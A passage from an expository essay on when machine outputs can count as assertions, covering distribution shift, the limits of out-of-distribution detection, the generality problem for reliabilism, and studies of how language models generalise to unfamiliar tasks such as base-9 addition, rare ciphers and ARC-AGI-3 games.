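If the invented "yes" about the lift is an unwarranted assertion, the railway would like to know in advance which questions produce such answers. For the template program, an engineer can check whether any template covers lifts. The language model has no templates to check. Its makers trained it on one body of data, and the railway then installed it for its own purpose, so a question can fall outside the data, the purpose, or both.

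### Three kinds of shift

A learned system's training examples pair an input x, such as a question, with an answer y. The training distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each input comes up, and p(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. When a language model learns to predict text, x is the text so far and y is the next piece. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs and answers in use follow a different distribution from those in training.

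In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a system that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the system may have learned to tell the two animals apart only in photographs.

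In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. At the station, the correct answer to "When is the last train to York?" changes whenever the timetable does. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind, because the change happens outside the learning process and no system can withstand arbitrary changes in how answers depend on inputs. Somebody has to supply new information, which the station does by giving the language model the current timetable along with each question. This turns the concept shift into a covariate shift, because the timetable is now part of x and the rule for reading an answer off a timetable stays the same.

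Inputs may also call for new kinds of answer, which researchers call semantic shift. A system that can only output "cat" or "dog" cannot correctly label a picture of an aeroplane. Out-of-scope queries put task chatbots in the same position. A language model can write any sentence, including the correct answer, but it may still lack the fact it needs.

### The car dealer's chatbot

A system's designed domain depends on what people want it for, and it can be very different from the training distribution, which depends on the data. For example, Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". To find out how general the chatbot was, he asked it for a Python script, which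 had nothing to do with the dealership, and it wrote one.

Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, expected shoppers to ask what to do about a brake light or how to book a service. Its chief executive confirmed the story of the script. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say "silly things" and said 99% failed, which would leave about 30 successes. The count is the supplier's own, but Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused and insisted on talking about cars.

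Writing Python was outside the chatbot's designed domain but almost certainly inside the training distribution, since the public web contains a vast number of Python scripts. The table gives an example of each combination for a chatbot of this kind, assuming it can't look anything up.

| | Inside the training distribution | Outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the designed domain** | A driver asks what to do when the brake light comes on | A driver asks about a safety recall announced after the training data ended |
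| **Outside the designed domain** | A visitor asks for a Python script | A visitor asks who won last night's local election |

Freiman and Miller's phrase "contexts for which they were not programmed" covers three of these four cells, but their claim is much less plausible for the Python script than for the recall. A script is not an assertion, but a system that can write a script can usually explain what each line does, and that explanation would be as meaningful and relevant as anything the system says about brake lights. The answer about the recall is more dangerous because drivers reasonably expect a dealer's chatbot to know about recalls.

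The driver's question may not look unusual either. "Is there a recall on my car?" could have appeared in the training data thousands of times, but the data don't pair it with today's correct answer.

The dealer can also change the designed domain in a minute, without changing the training distribution, by telling the system to discuss only cars or allowing it to help with anything.

### Models trained on the public web

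Placing a question in the table requires knowing what the training distribution contains. This is easy for a small classifier, but the developers of large language models seldom publish their data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reviewed studies of how language systems handle new cases and found that a growing share never examined how their test data related to the training data. The review called the shifts in these studies "assumed", and suggested that the main cause was ever larger training sets, which are often not public. *OODBench* (2026) makes a similar point about models that process images and text. Older tests introduced categories that were absent from the training set, but nobody can verify that a category is absent from open-ended web data.

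Publishing the data would not be enough to determine whether an input is out of distribution, because almost any long input is rare. Suppose each word of a 20-word question has, on average, a 1 in 10 chance of appearing given the words before it. The whole question then has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰, so even an enormous collection of text may not contain it. If "out of distribution" meant that an exact input was improbable, nearly every conversation would be out of distribution.

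"Outside the domain" is a useful term only for kinds of input, so whether it applies depends on how one sorts inputs into kinds. The traveller's question about the lift is ordinary if it is classed as a question about station equipment, but it may be rare if the class is questions about equipment that come with a document that doesn't cover it, since each part is familiar but the combination is new.

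Some recent work replaces the unknown distribution with something researchers can measure. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares P, the user prompts in a model's fine-tuning data, with Q, the prompts it receives after release. Both come from a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The paper uses a measure called MAUVE, on which a score near 0 means that two sets of texts differ strongly. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places scored 0.05.

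Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned small models on one set of prompts and tested them on another. GPT-4o judged the models' replies against those of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts like the test prompts. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. A reply can lose because it is shorter or less polished, so this figure isn't the share of false answers. Since P covers only fine-tuning, a prompt can be far from P even if the model learned a lot about its subject earlier.

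In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) defined "outside the domain" by the model's internal processing rather than by the input. To start with a case where they knew what was unfamiliar, they trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories without typos, then put one typo in each of a growing share of the words in new stories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "concepts" from a large stock. It needed nearly 30% more concepts when every word had a typo than when none did. Their full measure adds together the surprise of the active concepts, which is higher for rarely used ones, and the autoencoder's error in reproducing the original activity.

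They also tested larger models on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words contained an error, and to 68.8% when 75% did. Text on the web is full of typing errors, so they can hardly be out of distribution for this model in the original sense. The redefinition therefore describes a different property, because a familiar kind of input may disturb the model's processing and a new kind may not.

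*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, observes that broad training covers more cases, but laws, tools, dialects and the task itself can still change afterward. A model can also look robust only because a test resembles its training data. On this view, a developer has to keep monitoring a language model after deployment, because certifying it once isn't enough.

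### What a detector can learn

The railway might want a detector that flags unfamiliar questions before the language model answers them. The usual detectors rely on a trained classifier. Some measure whether an input's internal features lie far from those of the training inputs, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither is a measure of whether the input is unfamiliar. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

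In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the classifier to separate dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. In a test with text, they set a detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar examples, and it also accepted more than 90% of the examples from each of two other collections. One of these collections involved the same task as the training data, and accepting its examples does no harm if the system answers them correctly.

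An "anything else" class helps only when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. This supports the earlier explanation of why a 151st class helped task chatbots so little.

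A language model assigns a probability to every text, but it can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs just by flagging improbable ones. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally improbable among familiar inputs, so a detector that uses only the familiar curve can't distinguish them. Yet if the two groups are equally common, the odds are about 7 to 1 that 2 is unfamiliar and about 400 to 1 that −2 is familiar.

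Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that this ignorance can defeat every possible detector. They set out the theory at greater length in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). A detector learns from a sample of the familiar distribution D_I. In use, an unknown share π of its inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution D_O, so it faces the mixture

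D = (1 − π) · D_I + π · D_O

The detector should classify the familiar inputs correctly and reject the others, and its risk is the average loss from its errors. Detection is learnable for a range of possible situations if a single algorithm, given enough training examples, can get arbitrarily close in every situation to the lowest risk that the available rules allow. The algorithm has no access to D_O or π.

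If the range includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because the familiar and unfamiliar distributions may overlap. Suppose "Is there a recall on my car?" makes up 10% of a dealer's familiar questions, where it concerns old recalls, and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, where it concerns recalls since the training data ended. If π is the share of all questions that are unfamiliar, rejecting this question adds (1 − π) × 0.1 to the error rate, and accepting it adds π × 0.2. When π is 0.1, rejecting adds 0.09 and accepting adds 0.02, so the detector should accept. When π is 0.5, rejecting adds 0.05 and accepting adds 0.10, so it should reject. The training sample is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use it to make the better choice each time.

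Fang and colleagues showed that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions do not overlap. Their theorem assumes that for any input, some available rule rejects it, that there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept, and that the rules have a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension means that there is a largest number of inputs that the rules can divide in every possible way, which is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. It is not enough here because the sample of familiar inputs leaves gaps and gives no information about what belongs in them.

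Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. For example, it is learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite and the rules are flexible enough. The set of texts of limited length is finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts that are 100 pieces long, so the guarantee has little practical value. When there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each of them, a single rule comes close to the best possible result both on the familiar inputs and on any unfamiliar inputs that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

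Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, dropped all restrictions on the rules and found that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs still does not guarantee that detection is learnable. Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always at least a fixed distance τ apart. The detector can then safely accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as examples accumulate. But if the familiar inputs could be spread over an unlimited area, nobody can state in advance how many examples the detector will need.

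Language may not have such a gap. Suppose the station installs a live signal from the lift. "Is the lift at platform 4 working?" and "Was the lift at platform 4 working?" differ by one word, but the signal provides the answer only to the first. A measure of distance that ignores tense would put the two questions very close together.

### Reliability and the choice of a class

Most people who use a learned system know nothing about its training distribution. At best they know a single success rate. Suppose that a system answers 95% of familiar questions and 60% of unfamiliar ones correctly, and that one question in ten is unfamiliar. Its overall success rate is

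0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 85.5% + 6% = 91.5%

This figure is accurate, but it misleads someone with an unfamiliar question, whose chance of a wrong answer is 40% rather than 8.5%. Unfamiliar questions make up a tenth of the total but produce nearly half of the errors. If their share rises to three in ten, overall accuracy drops to 84.5%, although the system has not changed.

Reliabilism, a theory in epistemology, holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) applies this to learned systems. If people form beliefs from a model's outputs, their chance of being right equals the model's accuracy over "the relevant set of situations". To determine whether the traveller's belief about the lift is justified, the theory has to specify which situations are relevant, and therefore which accuracy rate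 matters.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists cannot do this. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree nearby and believes that it is a maple. The events in her eyes and brain that caused this belief happen only once, and only a repeatable type of process can be reliable. The same events belong to any number of types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and judging that a tree is a maple from the typical shape of its leaves is more reliable. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, yet Smith is doing that too, because the window is a solid, though transparent, obstruction.

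Conee and Feldman require a solution to choose the relevant type on principle rather than case by case, to give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to avoid covertly relying on another theory, for example by defining the type as "belief based on adequate evidence". They consider the prospects "worse than bleak". For their discussion, they borrow the philosopher William Alston's definition, on which a type is reliable if it would yield mostly truths over a wide range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter". If unfamiliar questions are rare, a learned system could meet this standard and still do badly on all of them.

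The designed domain and the training distribution each suggest a relevant type, but neither solves the problem. "Answers to questions within the system's purpose" is too broad because it groups the brake light with the recall. "Answers to familiar questions" is better, but people have to sort questions into kinds before they can call any of them familiar, and that sorting requires the same choice the type was supposed to settle.

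Statisticians face a similar difficulty, the reference class problem. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) states it formally for a case that belongs to two classes with different rates, where neither class contains the other. When one class does contain the other, the narrower one is usually the better guide, so anyone who knows that her question is unfamiliar should go by 60% and not 91.5%. Suppose instead that the station's system answers 90% of questions in French and 50% of questions about lifts correctly, and someone asks about a lift in French. Neither class contains the other, so neither rate has priority. The railway could count only French questions about lifts, but it may have very few. If it keeps narrowing the class until only this question is left, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, and the railway can't know which without knowing whether the answer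 was true.

The philosopher Michael Bishop argued that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. It arises whenever people support a belief by citing the reliability of its source, as the traveller would if she trusted the "yes" because the information point is right 91.5% of the time. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) replied that the original problem is specific to process reliabilism and a few theories like it. Even if Conee is right about the theories, the traveller still has to decide which success rate to use.

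She can only use a class of questions she can recognise. She knows she is asking about a lift, but she can't see that the system's timetable contains nothing about lifts. The railway can see both, and could publish separate success rates for questions about trains and questions about equipment. A low rate for equipment would give her a reason, hidden by the overall rate, to doubt the "yes".

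## How far learned systems carry over to new kinds of case

A template program needs separate templates for trains and lifts, but a learned system uses the same network for every question, so what it learned from texts about trains, hotels and broken printers may help it answer a question about a lift. Researchers have measured how much carries over by giving language models familiar tasks with altered rules, by training small models on data the researchers fully control and, most recently, by having models play games that come without instructions.

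### How a system can answer a question nobody scripted

"Is the lift working?" and "Is the elevator in service?" share few words, but a trained language model usually represents them similarly because they occur in similar contexts and call for similar replies. The model can then apply what it has learned about one wording to the other, whereas a script needs a pattern that fits both.

A model can also combine steps that it learned separately. Suppose it has learned from some examples to find when a train arrives, and from others to find the next departure after a given time. It may then be able to plan a journey with a change of trains, even if its training included no such journey. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) studied this situation in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Their training data contained single steps, but no complete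 solutions to the target task and no questions paired with final answers. The model uses chain-of-thought reasoning, which means that it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It starts each step from the result of the previous one and uses the same learned procedure each time.

Liang and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, the error on the whole task is at most k times the sum of the errors on the sub-tasks, where k is the number of tokens the model writes per step. The multiplier doesn't depend on the number of steps, but the sum may still grow with it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a fifty-step task only about 61%. In experiments on an artificial task and on school mathematics problems, models generalized from short tasks to longer ones and to new combinations. Explicitly keeping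 track of where they were in the task was crucial to this.

The prompt can also supply a rule that the model never learned. If it contains "2 → 5, 3 → 7, 4 → 9, 10 →", a model may continue with 21, although nobody trained it to double a number and add one. The network's settings stay the same, but the examples change what it computes. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) tested a harder version, in which networks trained on artificial data had to predict what would have happened if an input had been different. For example, if a train left at 10.15, normally takes an hour and arrived at 11.22, it would have arrived at 11.37 had it left at 10.30. The answer combines the normal journey time with the unexplained delay of seven minutes. The ability emerged, and carried over to unfamiliar inputs, only when the training data were diverse. This makes sense, because a model trained on the same rule throughout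 can memorise it and make no use of the examples in the prompt.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

If a model has learned addition in general, it should be able to add in base 9 almost as well as in base 10. In base 9, one carries at nine instead of ten, so 15 + 26 makes 42 rather than 41. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to test four language models of the time on 11 tasks. They kept each task's general procedure but changed the conditions under which the model carried it out.

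A model might fail simply because it overlooked the altered rule, so Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks. These were easier questions whose answers depended on the rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. The table shows some results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Correct under usual rule | Correct under altered rule | Comprehension check under altered rule |
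|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Locating objects from compass directions | Map turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

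In the chess test, GPT-4 correctly judged the legality of 53.6% of the openings, which is little better than guessing because half of them were legal. Yet it could always say where the knights and bishops started, so it could state the new rule correctly and still fail to apply it. Someone who tested its understanding by asking it to explain the rule would have overestimated the accuracy of its answers.

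The altered tasks may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues accept that they could not match the difficulty exactly, and that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had little time. They suspect that people would cope with enough time, but they didn't test any. GPT-4's scores in other bases suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which needs letters as extra digits, but only 38.6% in base 9. Bases 8 and 16 are further from base 10 than base 9 is, but they are common in computing, so they probably appeared more often in GPT-4's training data.

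Putting 16 worked additions in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, and in base 8 it reached 99.9%. It also scored 99.9% in base 10 under the same conditions, so it still made over a hundred times as many mistakes in base 9 as in base 10. In base 11, a single example lowered its score from 56.5% to 25.7%, but further examples raised it to 86.9%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and a model that was good at the usual version tended to be good at the altered one, so some general ability did carry over.

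Later tests found the same weakness in small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful outputs. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings) fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems contained false premises, and that of a model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models tended to recite what they had memorised instead of applying the new premise. At the station, the equivalent mistake would be to describe the usual way to the York train even though the prompt includes a notice that the footbridge is closed.

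Models that reason at length before they answer seem better at applying facts or rules that differ from what they learned. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) altered single links in the chain of causes by which a drug affects a disease. All the models found changes in the middle of the chain harder than changes at its surface, but the difference was smallest for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini when the prompt supplied the relevant facts. *CTE-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict how software will behave after a change to its rules. It includes a small side experiment, which it calls preliminary, on changes with delayed effects. Of only 37 affected steps, DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted 20 correctly (54.1%) with reasoning switched off and 29 (78.4%) with it switched on. This suggests that time to reason helps a model apply an unusual rule, but doesn't show that models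 handle unusual rules as well as familiar ones.

### Improbable answers

A model's accuracy can also vary when the rule stays the same. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that, because developers train language models mainly to predict text from the internet, the models would do better on tasks that are common there and when the correct answer is itself a probable piece of text. The second effect would be odd in a task with exactly one right answer, such as decoding a cipher.

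A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding works the same way for every shift, but GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three, and only 2% with a shift of two. The likely reason is that people often write about a shift of one, the obvious textbook example, and a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, but hardly ever about a shift of two. Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words, but only 3% from the second letters. It correctly applied the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit in 33% of cases, but an equally simple formula with no special use in none.

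GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a more probable piece of text. On one simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with prior probability, shows how a model can choose a wrong sentence because it is more probable as ordinary text. Suppose the model decodes a cipher imprecisely, so the coded message favours the right sentence over a wrong one by only 9 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more probable as ordinary text, the combined odds favour the wrong sentence by about 11 to 1. If the model decoded the cipher more precisely, so that the message favoured the right sentence by 1,000 to 1,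 the combined odds would favour the right sentence by 10 to 1. Better decoding weakens the effect but may not remove it, because some right answers are even less probable as ordinary text.

Errors of this kind tend to look like good answers. In one case, GPT-4 had to decode a message in a cipher with the rare shift of 12. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". This answer is fluent and about the right length, so someone who couldn't decode the message herself would have no reason to suspect it.

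A year later, the same researchers repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that most of the difference between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter ones correctly. But the difference came back when they made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words to be sorted began with "i", the model did clearly worse at putting them in reverse alphabetical order, the rarer task, than in alphabetical order.

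The probability of the answer still had a large effect. The accuracy of o1 at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model also wrote more reasoning before improbable answers and, for some tasks, before rare variants of the task that it got right as often as the common ones. Newer models may well do better, particularly if they can write and run a small program to decode the message, as McCoy and colleagues suggested. Such a program would work equally well whether the letters are shifted by two places or three.

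### When researchers know the training data

None of these tests could show that a task was absent from training, since the developers had not published their data. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tries to get around this by comparing results on programming problems in obscure languages with results in mainstream ones. The obscure-language versions are probably rarer in the training data, but the comparison doesn't show exactly what a model was trained on.

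Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, removed the uncertainty by training models from scratch on strings of letters. They used two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each model had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

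In one experiment, the training data covered three of the four possible sequences: the alphabet operation twice, and the two operations in either order. The models solved new strings with these sequences perfectly. The fourth sequence was moving the first letter to the end twice. Although the models had practised this move many times, they gave a completely correct response in only 0.01% of cases. Typically they wrote out the reasoning correctly and then gave a wrong answer. In another experiment, the models had seen the two operations in only one order and had to carry them out in the other. They got every answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but they wrote the wrong steps. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tried to add or remove letters to make four.

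Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem about the error on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_train is the average error on the n training examples, R_test is the expected error in use, and B is the largest possible error on a single case. Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Because the error can never exceed B, the bound is uninformative once Δ reaches one half. For a sequence of operations that never occurs in training, Δ is 1. The theorem is therefore consistent with either success or failure on the new sequence, and only the experiments show that the models fail.

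How much this reveals about large language models depends on why the small ones failed, and size alone doesn't seem to be the reason. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and a similar one when they further trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on such data. But training on two operations in three fixed sequences does little to teach a model that each operation is a separate step. Large models train on texts in which the same steps occur in a great many combinations. *Counterfactual reasoning* found this kind of diversity essential, and the models that Liang and colleagues trained on separate steps did learn to combine them. Zhao and colleagues also accept that they can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's undisclosed training data.

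The models quickly learned the missing sequence when examples of it made up about 1.5 in every 10,000 items of further training, which suggests they were already close to having the ability. But such a quick repair is also a reason for caution about improvements in large models. A developer who learns of an embarrassing failure can remove it with a few examples, and users may mistake the repair for a more general ability.

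Training for reasoning can fail to carry over even to problems in the same format. The model in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) learned through reinforcement learning to solve number puzzles by derivation. To find x when 2x + 3 = 17, for example, derivation means subtracting 3 and halving the result, while a cruder method is to try one number after another. On puzzles with the same format but functions it had not practised on, the model largely abandoned derivation and guessed all the digits at once.

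### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, is the most direct recent test of whether a system can cope with an unfamiliar context. The player gets no instructions, so it has to find out by trial what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

Completing a level doesn't by itself show that a player has understood it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that had learned nothing in advance and explored systematically, keeping a map of the situations it had reached. On a preview version of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents based on the best language models of the time. The full benchmark discourages this approach by scoring efficiency,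 comparing the number of actions a system needs with the median for people who completed the same level in tests with about 500 members of the public.

Scores rose quickly. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%, as revised in April. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

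The two set-ups differ in their harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

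Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes software for running such systems, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with the other results.

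The gap means that a low score in the Standard harness is poor evidence that a model can't work out the rules of a new game, because it may have worked them out and then lost them. The ability to handle a new context also belongs to the whole system, not just the trained network. A railway could install the same model at two information points and find that only one can follow a complicated enquiry to the end. Comparisons between models have to use the same harness, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%, not with Sol's tripled score.

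Astra's result may not show a general ability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy optimisation of the prompts. That may account for some of the 99.9%, but the score in the neutral harness is still about 125 times the best score in March. A more serious doubt is that the games may already have been familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how earlier tests in the series became vulnerable to overfitting as training data came to target them, and developers can also practise on games of this kind. If they did, the hidden games would be new individually but familiar as a type. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the world.

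Still, the results count against the claim that machines cannot make meaningful, relevant statements in contexts for which nobody programmed them. While playing, Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it had made up for the game. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Others set out rules that nobody had told it. Whether or not such notes are assertions, they describe a new situation accurately enough to act on. They are also easier to check than most answers, because a wrong note about a game soon leads to a move that fails.

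### Range, reliability and foreseeable errors

Whether learned systems have escaped the restriction that Freiman and Miller described depends on what counts as escaping it. They clearly pass the least demanding test, which is to say something meaningful and relevant on a wide range of subjects that nobody prepared them for. Even GPT-4, in 2023, gave correct answers in base 9 more than a third of the time, and a car dealer's chatbot could write a program. Descartes argued that a machine would need a separate arrangement for each kind of occasion. A single network that decodes ciphers, judges chess openings and works out the rules of new games is strong evidence against this. Like a person, such a network still can't report the state of a lift it has no information about.

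A stricter test is whether the systems are equally reliable on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Every language model that researchers have examined closely has failed this test, though the gap has narrowed on simpler tasks. The difference in accuracy between first-letter and second-letter acronyms was 73 percentage points for GPT-4 and 0.1 points for o1, but o1's accuracy on ciphers still varied by 45 points with the probability of the answer. Astra's scores suggest that the gap may now be small where a system can discover the rules by trial and remember them, but games don't test whether it is as reliable about obscure facts as about well-known ones. Equal reliability is also a demanding standard. A railway clerk is more likely to be wrong about an unusual ticket than an ordinary one, but people don't conclude from this that she can speak only from a script.

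People who rely on a system's answers need to be able to foresee its errors. A person's mistakes are fairly easy to anticipate, because people generally find the same things difficult. For example, someone who can decode ciphers with shifts of one and three can also decode one with a shift of two. GPT-4 could decode the first two but not the third, and a user would not have guessed this from its successes. She also could not have checked whether the correct answer was an improbable one without already knowing it.

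The errors follow a general pattern, which McCoy and colleagues predicted from the way developers train the models. A researcher with access to a large collection of web text can estimate which tasks are rare, but none of this helps a traveller at an information point.

Freiman and Miller listed strange errors as a separate difference between human and machine assertion, citing a man whose card was charged 81 billion dollars for petrol. This difference has lasted better than the restriction to a context. The errors have also become harder to deal with, because anyone can see that 81 billion dollars is wrong, while a wrongly decoded message may be a sensible sentence. Greater accuracy reduces the harm but gives users fewer chances to learn where the errors lie. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a passenger who asks one question a day will wait almost three years, on average, for the first wrong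 answer.

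## When a system should withhold an assertion, and whether it can tell

Travellers can rarely predict which of a system's answers will be wrong, so it would help if the system withheld the doubtful ones. The station's language model, for example, could have replied that it had no information about the lift. To do this reliably, a system needs a standard for its answers and a way to check whether each one meets it.

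### Knowledge and its rivals

Williams and Bayne list four norms that philosophers have proposed for human assertion: a speaker may assert something only if she knows it, only if she believes it, only if she is justified in believing it, or only if it is true. Suppose a station clerk has no idea whether the lift is working, says that it is, and happens to be right. Only the truth norm allows this. If instead she believes out of optimism that the lift is working, but it is broken, only the belief norm allows her to say that it works. The knowledge norm is the strictest, because on most accounts knowing something requires a justified, true belief.

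In a book published in 2000, Williamson defended the knowledge norm partly by discussing lotteries. Suppose the organisers of a million-ticket lottery have drawn the winner but not announced it. A friend who hasn't seen the result tells a ticket holder, "Your ticket did not win." The friend is almost certainly right, but the ticket holder can fairly complain that the friend doesn't know that. Good odds alone don't seem to entitle anyone to make the flat statement. Ordinary conversation also supports the knowledge norm. People challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", and "The lift is working, but I don't know whether it is" sounds odd even though both halves could be true.

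A common objection is that the norm condemns people who have done nothing wrong, such as a clerk who trusts a green light on the control panel just after the lift has failed. Williamson replies that she broke the rule but isn't to blame, because she had every reason to think she was following it. Similarly, a driver with a faulty speedometer can break the speed limit through no fault of her own.

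The reply is reasonable, but it means a speaker can't always tell whether she is following the norm. This matters more for a machine, because its designer has to give it a rule it can apply with the information it has. It is also unclear whether a language model knows or believes anything. But Freiman and Miller ask only that a machine's output conform to a norm derived from the human one, and a designer can try to derive such a norm from reliability.

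### A threshold for answering

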